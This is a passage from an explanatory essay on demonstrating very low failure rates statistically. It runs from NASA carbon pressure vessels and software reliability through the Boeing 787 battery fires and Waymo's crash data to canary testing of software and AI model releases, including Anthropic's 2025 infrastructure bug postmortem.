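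Murthy and Phoenix do not give the number of vessels or the exact load. Suppose there were ten, loaded to 10% above the flight stress in the carbon example, and all had that example's flaw. The chance of any bursting in nine years would be 1.4%, so a clean record would be very likely even with bad fibre. Without a model, ten clean vessels support the same bound as ten clean F/A-18s, so up to 26% of such vessels could still burst within nine years at that load. If β is 0.25, more than half the chance of seeing a burst in those nine years fell in the first year.

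### Later tests on carbon vessels

NASA has since run much larger tests on carbon. In one program, engineers built about 200 small carbon vessels and held many of them at 1.33 to 1.6 times their operating pressure. The tests at the three lowest pressures lasted about four and a half years. The engineers also held strands of the same type of fibre under load for a week. Of the 708 strands that reached the load, 48 broke within the week.

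The results agree with the model that the hazard falls over time. *Mechanics Leading to Stress Rupture Failure* (Parker and Prosser, 2026) reports that most failures come soon after the load reaches its full level, and that failures then become rarer. The paper attributes this to the epoxy, which carries a small part of the load at first but slowly relaxes and passes it to the fibres. The stress in the fibres rises fastest at the start and then levels off. Measurements of 17 vessels over 1,385 hours suggest that it would rise by 3.3% on average over ten years, with an upper bound of 5.4%. Only a vessel already within a few percent of its burst strength will therefore fail.

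This explanation conflicts with the power law, under which every vessel's chance of bursting keeps growing with time, however low the load. In the new explanation, a vessel with enough spare strength never fails from stress rupture. In 2014 Reeder, also of NASA, described a different model in which existing proof tests might protect a vessel for as long as 10 trillion years, but warned that only experiments could show whether the model was accurate.

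The tests also cast doubt on how engineers estimate ρ and β for carbon. Vessels fail so rarely at operating pressure that engineers must test at far higher pressures and extrapolate downwards. Parker and Prosser (2026), in *Proof Test Screening as a Mitigation Against Stress Rupture Failure*, argue that such extreme loads may change how the vessels fail. They also found that the strengths of strands and of small vessels followed different statistical curves, although both used the same type of carbon fibre. Earlier, NASA had credited its strand tests with greatly reducing the uncertainty in its predictions for the Space Station's vessels. The concern about extreme loads would also apply to the carbon lead units in Murthy and Phoenix's examples, which need a very high stress to be useful.

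Parker and Prosser propose relying on the proof test instead. A proof test at 1.25 times operating pressure stretches the wrap about 25% more than operating pressure does. If ten years at operating pressure stretches the wrap by only another 5.4%, the fibres never come near the stress they have already survived. Dividing 25% by 5.4% gives a safety factor of 4.6. The proof test checks every flight vessel, so this approach does not depend on a few lead units having the same flaw as the fleet. Geoff Vining, a statistician who worked on the tests, told Virginia Tech (2026) that a vessel that survives its first stress test "will last literally forever".

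This conclusion depends on the proof test not weakening the vessel. Engineers can burst a vessel only once, so they compared groups. The 44 vessels burst after a long hold were, as a group, as strong as the 66 burst without one. A fault at the test site cut the hold from 53 days to 15 hours for 65 of the 74 vessels at the highest pressure, so the evidence is thinner there. The argument also does not cover vessels that operate in much hotter or more radioactive conditions than the proof test, or Kevlar vessels, whose hazard rises with age. For carbon, Parker and Prosser still want strain measurements from each type of flight vessel before anyone relies on the method, because their ten-year figures come from small test vessels held under pressure for about two months.

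## Very rare failures: the Boeing 787 battery and driverless cars

NASA's engineers could make lead vessels fail sooner by raising the pressure, but testers can't speed up software failures in the same way. Software fails when a particular combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, and testers seldom know which combination to look for. To learn how often this happens, they have to run the program on the inputs it will meet in use and wait for failures.

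Lower failure rates take longer to show. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, or four months on one machine. Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take one machine about 340,000 years to show.

The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Those aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in all. Even if none of them had the failure, that would show only that the rate is below 3 in 100 million hours, 30 times the limit.

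### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined ways to shorten the wait in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

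Butler and Finelli give software a failure rate, even though it does not wear out, because its inputs vary while the program stays fixed. If a fraction p of inputs produces a wrong output and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), the same formula as for the pumps with bad seals. A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To meet the requirement, p must be below about 2.8 in a million billion.

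Engineers usually fix each bug as they find it, and can extrapolate from the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

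Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, increasing the mean time to failure by a factor of 3.7 took about 12 times as much testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every fix may also introduce a new fault, so the hours before the last fix are weaker evidence of reliability than the hours after it.

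Butler and Finelli found one exception. A program that receives few inputs in service, but can process each one quickly in a test, may go through a lifetime of inputs in a short time. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the program receives one input a day, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. This does not help with a flight control program, because its inputs already arrive that fast.

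### What a clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked a question closer to what a user wants to know: if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t? They assume a constant failure rate λ and start from ignorance, treating every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ clean hours, the probability density of λ is t₀ × exp(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is exp(−λt), and averaging this over all the possible rates gives

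chance of running another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of running cleanly for another 1,000, a 10% chance of another 9,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million. A user who wants a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours must first have seen a billion.

Treating all rates as equally likely favours high ones, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic. They also ask what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer already gives it a 46% chance before the test, which raises this only to 50%.

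### Evidence other than testing

If testing cannot provide enough confidence, the engineer's initial belief about the program needs other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini first consider the track record of the people and methods behind the program. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next program falls short. Developers can also rarely show that the earlier programs reached such a low failure rate.

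Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if failures were independent. Testing for shared failures directly would also take too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a thousand times the rate expected if failures were independent. A 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no shared failure.

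Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the real world correctly, and the proof itself may contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini expected that proof might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case. In their calculation, combining a good development record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

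They therefore advise designing the system so that its software doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. A simple, separate safety mechanism can take over when the main one fails. British nuclear guidance at the time let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail no less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure, which is feasible for many systems.

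Some specialists replied that design faults should not be given probabilities, and asked for better engineering practice. Others accepted the argument and used it to defend the existing rules for airliner software, which set no numerical failure rate because nobody could verify one. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree with both groups. Without probabilities, they argue, nobody can say which set of practices gives better assurance. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other authors often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

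Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* for using reliability figures where they are available. Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

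Cheaper computing has also made it practical to test for rarer failures. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail less than once in a billion demands, and showing that takes 3 billion tests without a failure. At a tenth of a second per test, a hundred simulated copies would finish in about five weeks. But another program then has to judge the 3 billion answers. If the people who wrote it misread the specification in the same way as the developers, it has no chance of detecting the resulting fault, just as some inspection methods cannot detect a crack behind a fitting.

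The 2011 article also distinguishes the probability that a program has no faults from its failure rate, two quantities that standards tend to mix. Good practice aims to leave no faults, so it is evidence about the first quantity. If there are good grounds for 99% confidence that a program has no fault, the chance that it ever fails from a design fault is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies, whereas with a small constant failure rate that chance grows with every hour.

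### The Boeing 787 battery

Each Boeing 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, with eight cells in each. An overheated cell can vent gas and smoke. Boeing required the chance of a battery emitting smoke to be less than 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and its analysis put the rate of cell venting at about that level. The 787 entered service in late 2011.

On 7 January 2013, the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 vented in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The whole 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then, according to the US accident investigators' report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (NTSB, 2014).

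If the estimate had been right, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 hours was 0.0052. The chance of at least one was about 1 in 190, and the chance of two or more was

1 − exp(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) = 0.0000135

or about 1 in 74,000. If Boeing's figure is read as the rate for each battery instead of each aircraft, the chance is about 1 in 19,000.

The first fire alone was weaker evidence than one might think from the 1-in-190 figure. An airliner has many parts with an estimated failure rate, and investigators look at whichever one fails. If 200 parts each had a 1-in-190 chance of failing this early, at least one early failure would be more likely than not. But the chance that any of the 200 would fail twice, at 1 in 74,000 each, is below 0.3%, so bad luck was no longer a tenable explanation after the second venting.

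Two ventings in 52,000 hours suggest a rate of one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. At 95% confidence, the rate was at least one in about 146,000 hours, still almost 70 times the estimate.

Confirming Boeing's estimate would have taken 30 million flight hours without a venting, almost 600 times what the fleet had flown. Refuting it took far less time because the true rate was so much higher than the estimate that failures soon occurred. A small fleet is much less likely to expose an estimate that is only somewhat wrong. If the true rate had been five times the estimate, the chance of even one venting by January 2013 would have been 2.6%.

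The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells by the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed in service. Since a battery has eight cells, showing a rate of one venting in 10 million battery-hours takes about 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate by running for two years each. The weakness was that the industrial cells may not have represented the aircraft's. Their chemistry differed somewhat, and the NTSB found that GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the two types were used or the conditions they worked in. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that, in arguments from similar products, the new product may not belong to the population that supplied the record.

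Boeing also relied on a single test to conclude that an overheating cell would not set off its neighbours. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of an early version of the battery, and the others did not vent. At 95% confidence, one such result rules out only a probability of spreading above 95%. More such trials might have given the same result, since GS Yuasa ran the test at a mild temperature and without electrically grounding the battery case, which is grounded in the aircraft. When Japanese investigators later repeated the test on three batteries, the overheating spread in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one. US investigators found that it could spread even in an ungrounded battery at the battery's maximum operating temperature.

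After regulators grounded the 787, Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The changes were meant to make venting rarer, but the enclosure also protects the aircraft if a whole battery overheats. The aircraft's safety therefore depends much less on a venting rate that would take 30 million hours to confirm. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of solution for software.

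### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate with human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The study, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that showing reliability in deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. No developer had then logged much more than a million miles, so test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

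The 275 million miles are a minimum because the test allows no deaths. Like other zero-failure tests, it would reject many good designs. A car with half the human death rate would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers, a car with one-fifth of their death rate needs to drive about 710 million miles, and a car with half their death rate needs about 2.3 billion.

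Strigini defended the RAND conclusion in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and said it assumes that accident-free miles are the only evidence and that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The second assumption is hard to satisfy when developers keep updating the software.

### What Waymo's miles can show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven nearly the minimum distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

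It reports that Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 357 fewer, than human drivers would have had. That implies about 435 such crashes for human drivers and about 78 for Waymo. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other crash types. Its last column gives the 95% upper bound on Waymo's crash rate as a share of the human rate, treating the human rate as exact.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
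|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,030 | about 185 | 20% of the human rate |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 13% |
| Death alone, at the 2016 rate | about 3 | 0 to 3 | 100% to 260% |

If the human benchmark is fair, there are enough miles for a firm conclusion about the first three types, and an error of a third in the benchmark would not change it. For serious injuries, there have been enough miles only recently. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. At the benchmark rate in the table, that is about two crashes when 12 were expected, so the true reduction could have been as small as 48%.

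Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and there were only about three such crashes, so at most about three were fatal. Even if none was, the upper bound on the cars' death rate would be about the same as the human rate. If three were, it would be 2.6 times the human rate. The data therefore rule out only a death rate several times the human one. The cars' much lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, provided that their rare failures are no more lethal than human mistakes.

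*Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would reach 710 million miles in about two years and 2.3 billion in about ten. The fleet drives these miles in passenger service, so the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence builds up.

The totals also don't show how results differ between places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. There is little local evidence about severe crashes when Waymo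 enters a new city. It has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and human drivers would have had about two crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance at the five-city average rate. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be a 16% chance of no such crashes there. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, so their record provides little evidence about safety on country roads, which the national death rate includes.

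Software updates divide the evidence in the same way. A version that stays in service for eight weeks covers about 32 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 51 airbag crashes, about 7 crashes with a serious injury or death, and 0.35 deaths. Waymo could tell within eight weeks if an update had made its cars as likely as human drivers to have an airbag crash. For deaths, it has to assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, or find other evidence.

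## Canary groups for software releases and AI models

Companies that run websites, apps and AI models release new versions even more often than Waymo does, so each version has little time to build a record. They usually give a new version to a canary group first. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a common design, in which a company randomly assigns a small share of its users to either the new version or a fresh copy of the old one. If the new version does no worse, everyone gets it. Random assignment avoids a weakness of the Navy's sample, in which the most-used aircraft could differ from the rest in ways nobody had measured.

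### Requests instead of units

Each F/A-18 could have its own cracks, but all users of an AI model get the same model. Only the requests and their contexts vary, such as the language, the conversation length, the server used and the time since the last message. A canary group is therefore a sample of requests and contexts. Ten thousand short questions in English give almost no evidence about long conversations in Thai, however many people asked them.

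An AI model with no defect still gives some wrong or unhelpful answers, and users complain about some of its good ones. So unlike a crack at an aircraft's inspection site, a single complaint doesn't prove that there is a defect. Engineers have to show that complaints have become more frequent than the background rate, the rate at which they occur without a defect.

### A new failure or a rise in an old one

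Suppose a new version produces two extra bad answers in every 1,000. If they are of a kind that never occurred before, such as a completely blank reply, one case is enough to reveal the defect. By the detection formula in the first section, 1,500 requests give a 95% chance of at least one.

Now suppose that the extra bad answers look like ordinary ones, so the complaint rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. In 1,500 requests, the engineers would expect 30 complaints with the old version and 33 with the new. Chance alone often moves such a count by five or six, so a difference of three means nothing. The number of requests needed in each group is

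n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the complaint rates of the two versions. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test that flags 5% of harmless releases. The value z₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80%. The test raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The squared standard error is the term in square brackets divided by n, so setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

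For 2.0% and 2.2%, the term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0215 = 0.0411. Multiplying it by 2.80² (7.85) and dividing by 0.002² gives about 80,700 requests in each group. The table repeats the calculation for other rises.

| Extra bad answers | If they are of a new kind: requests for a 95% chance of one case | If they add to a 2% background: requests in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 149 | 1,140 |
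| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,820 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 598 | 13,800 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1,497 | 80,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 315,000 |

Halving the number of extra bad answers doubles the sample needed to detect a new kind of failure and roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect a rise in an existing one. The right-hand column also has lower power. Detecting the rise to 2.2% with 95% power would take about 133,600 requests in each group.

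If the old version still serves nearly all users, engineers know its complaint rate almost exactly, and the canary group needs only about 39,600 requests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers of AI applications to start with 5–10% of traffic and watch it for 24 to 48 hours. At a service with 100,000 requests a day, a 5% canary group would receive 10,000 requests in two days, enough to catch a new kind of failure that occurs once in 3,300 requests. The complaint rate, however, would have to rise from 2.0% to about 2.4% for an 80% chance of detection.

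### Giving both versions the same requests

The sample can be smaller if both versions answer the same requests and someone grades both answers. Neither version then gets harder requests than the other, and only the requests where one succeeds and the other fails help to compare them. If the versions differ in this way on 1% of requests, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2.0% to 2.2% takes about 19,600 requests, instead of 80,700 in each group when the groups get different requests.

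In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this method to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has made it worse. In their typical case, the model gets about half the questions right, and the cheaper version scores differently on about 10% of them. Ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2, so engineers would need five times as many questions for the same precision. They also point out that, because of rounding errors, the same model can give different answers on different hardware or when the server processes a request in a different batch, so some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed.

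Small differences in accuracy take large samples to detect. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calculates that 600 graded requests are enough to detect a 1.7-point drop in accuracy if the old and new versions disagree on 5% of requests, or a 3.4-point drop if they disagree on 20%. These figures assume a test that raises a false alarm 16% of the time. At the usual 5% rate, the sample would have to be about twice as large.

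Complaints cannot be paired in this way because each user sees only one answer. Pairing needs a grader, and the cost of grading limits the sample size. Pairing also works on stored conversations, before any user has seen the new model.

### A memory leak that takes hours to show

Some software defects take time to appear. A program with a memory leak keeps claiming memory without releasing it, until the device runs out and the program crashes. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes*, analyse a real canary test that detected a memory leak. When a user opened the app, the company assigned the device to the new or the old version with equal probability, and the devices reported out-of-memory crashes. A leak causes a crash within minutes on some devices and only after hours on others, depending on their memory and how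 people use them.

Devices also enter the test at different times, which statisticians call staggered entry, so many have used the new version for much less time than the test has been running. Suppose 10,000 devices enter evenly over 24 hours, the leak takes six hours to cause a crash, and 5% of users keep the app open that long. After eight hours, 3,333 devices have entered, but only about 42 have run the app long enough to crash. After 24 hours, about 375 have. After five hours, no device can have crashed from the leak, and a larger canary group would not help, just as testing more young airbag inflators could not have revealed Takata's defect.

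Engineers usually compare crash rates with methods that assume the new version multiplies the rate by the same factor at every moment after start-up. A leak breaks this assumption because it causes no extra crashes at first and many later. Lindon and Kallus estimate how many devices would have crashed by now if all of them had received the new version, and do the same for the old version. If 30 devices in the new group have crashed and each device had a 50% chance of being in that group, the estimate for the new version is 60. If 12 in the old group have crashed, the estimate for the old version is 24, so the new version would have caused about 36 extra crashes. The method does not predict whether the remaining devices will crash.

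Early results can also be misleading. In the simulation, outcomes arrive sooner under the new version, so it seems ahead at first, but the old version overtakes it later. A team that stopped at the first clear difference would have chosen the wrong version. In the real test, the extra crashes appeared almost immediately. That test shows that the method can catch a leak quickly, but it doesn't cover the harder case in which the first crashes take many hours to appear.

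### Repeated looks at the results

Engineers don't want to wait for a fixed sample while users' apps are crashing, so they check the results repeatedly. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues found that developers did this even with tests designed to be used once. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate when used once, five evenly spaced checks raise the rate to about 14%, ten to 19% and twenty to 25%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the rate approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

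Anytime-valid tests keep the false-alarm rate below 5% however often people look. One such test works as a bet against the claim that the new version is harmless. If that claim is true and the canary and comparison groups are the same size, each crash is equally likely to come from either group. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new version has doubled the crash rate, in which case two crashes out of three would come from the canary group. Each crash in the canary group multiplies the stake by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and each crash in the comparison group multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.

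If the version is harmless, the average of the two factors is 1, so the stake does not tend to grow. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore check the stake after every crash and stop the release when it reaches 20. With 20 crashes in the canary group and 10 in the other, the stake is 5.5, too low to stop the release. With 40 and 20, it is about 30. With 15 in each, it is 0.17.

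*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) applied anytime-valid tests to website experiments, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applied them to counts of software errors. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments and checked the results after every ten people, 241 times in all. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid test's false positive rate stayed below 5%.

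A test that allows repeated looks gives a less precise estimate at any given moment. By Lindon and Kallus's formula for one group, the interval around the estimate is at least about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so matching the precision of a single planned look takes at least about 2.4 times as much data. This hardly matters for severe faults, because the test can stop early, but it makes a small rise in complaints even harder to detect.

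Comparing averages can also hide harm to a minority. Netflix measures the delay between a user pressing play and the title starting. A release may leave the average unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which hurts people with slow connections most. The test by Lindon and colleagues therefore compares the whole distribution of delays. It also stops if the two versions differ by less than a preset limit, since a test that stops only when it finds a fault could run forever on a sound release.

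### Meta's health checks

Meta automatically checks every change to its live systems as the change spreads to more machines. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this process across thousands of services. After each step of the rollout, the system monitors the updated machines for a set period, called the bake time. If a check fails, most services automatically return to the old version. Some faults cause crashes at once, but others appear only after hours of traffic, and the system cannot wait indefinitely because other changes are queued.

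The simplest checks use a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%. Others compare the updated machines with machines still running the old version, which works better for slow faults and for services whose traffic changes during the day. A team can also turn off a check for the smallest canary groups, where there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

If the error limit is 1% and the normal error rate is 0.5%, a sound version will exceed the limit in about 8% of checks based on 200 requests. If a fault raises the true rate to 1.5%, the same check misses it 42% of the time. With 2,000 requests, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.2%. Skipping the check in the first step therefore prevents many false alarms, but more users have the new version before anyone looks for faults.

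False alarms were the system's main drawback. They delayed releases, and engineers who saw too many stopped investigating them. Checks also became outdated as the services changed. Meta began to measure how often each check was wrong, and it let teams replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data before using it. In one year the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures to check this figure and found it only slightly too low.

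KL and colleagues give no matching figure for missed faults. They warn that a check so loose that it never fires catches nothing, so fewer false alarms are an improvement only if detection has not fallen too. NASA's engineers faced the same trade-off when they chose the pressure for their lead vessels, but they had to calculate both rates from a model, whereas Meta can measure them from past releases.

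### Checking many groups of users

A model can improve on average while getting worse for speakers of one language or users with one type of task. Checking each group separately can reveal this, but each group has less data. To detect a rise in the complaint rate from 2.0% to 2.2% in each of 32 languages, a company needs 80,700 requests per language with each version, or about 2.6 million for the new version alone.

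Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, study two rules for deciding whether to release a model after such a check. Under the "no detected harm" rule, the company releases the new model unless the data show that performance for some group has dropped by more than a set tolerance. Under a non-inferiority rule, it releases the model only if the data show that performance has not dropped by more than the tolerance for any group. With little data, nearly every model passes the first rule and almost none passes the second.

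In their simulations, each group has 512 test cases, and the company tolerates a drop of up to 2 points. When the new model is slightly better for everyone, the non-inferiority rule passes it 96% of the time with one group, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. The rate falls because the model must pass in every group. It passes in each one about 95.6% of the time, and 0.956^32 is about 0.24. With 2,048 cases per group, it passes almost every time, even with 32 groups.

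In the other scenario, one group loses 2.2 points. The "no detected harm" rule releases this model in 92.7% of trials with one group and 99.7% with 32. The release rate rises because testing more groups requires stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms. The non-inferiority rule releases the model in less than 3% of trials in both cases.

The 99.7% figure comes from a mild harm, only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, which no test of this size could reliably detect. In a second example from the paper, the drop is four times the tolerance and the standard error is half the drop. The first rule still releases the model 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the second rule.

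These results come mainly from simulations. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on small models that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test cases per digit, every new model failed, including versions that were more accurate on average. They used a cautious bound that makes no assumption about how the scores vary. With that bound, a new model exactly as good as the old one needs about 6,700 cases per digit just to bring the margin of error below the 3-point tolerance.

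A canary test that finds no significant rise in complaints after 10,000 requests does not show that the complaint rate stayed at 2.0%. If the rate is still 2.0%, the test needs about 60,600 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2.2%.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on several types of chip and also offers them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In August and early September 2025, three faults in this infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company took weeks to find the faults, although it normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small canary groups first.

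The first bug began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

A canary group of 373 requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request even when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. But the effect was hard to recognise, because most people would see only a slightly worse answer than usual. Anthropic does not say how often a misrouted request led to a bad answer. If one in ten did, and 2% of answers were bad anyway, the rate of bad answers would have risen from 2.0% to 2.08% in early August, and detecting that rise would take about 490,000 requests in each group. With 16% of requests misrouted, the rate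 would have risen to 3.6%, which would take only about 1,670 requests in each group to detect.

The calculation assumes that the comparison group was unaffected, which may not be true when the fault is in routing. If the same faulty system routes requests from both groups, both get worse together and the difference between them stays at zero. A larger canary group would not reveal the fault. Engineers would have to compare results with those from before the change, or compare the servers with one another.

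The second bug, from 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. Such characters are rare in normal English answers. If the bug put them in one answer in 10,000, a program that looked for them would have had a 95% chance of finding a case in about 30,000 answers. Without such a program, reports of corrupted answers were mixed in with many other complaints. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, which moves this fault from the right-hand column of the table above to the left.

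The third bug was in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips. It sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, until engineers removed it in August 2025. A canary group of any size would have missed the bug if it did not include an affected combination of batch size and configuration.

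Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to the change in traffic that day.

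### When one user's requests go wrong together

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This concentrated the harm in fewer users than you would expect from the share of requests affected.

Suppose that 1,000 people send 100 requests each and 0.8% of the requests are misrouted to a bad server. If each request is misrouted independently, about 55% of the people reach a bad server at least once, most of them only once or twice. If the routing is completely sticky, eight people reach a bad server every time and the rest never do. A canary group of ten people sends 1,000 requests in either case, but it is almost certain to include an affected request if misrouting is independent and has only a 7.7% chance of including one if routing is sticky.

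Anthropic reports that about 30% of people who used its coding assistant, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That figure includes the days when the problem was at its worst, so it does not describe the early phase, when 0.8% of requests were affected. It also doesn't measure how sticky the routing was. If each request were misrouted independently, a person would have a 30% chance of being affected after about 45 requests at the 0.8% rate, but after only two at the 16% rate.

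Statisticians measure the effect of such clustering on a sample with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

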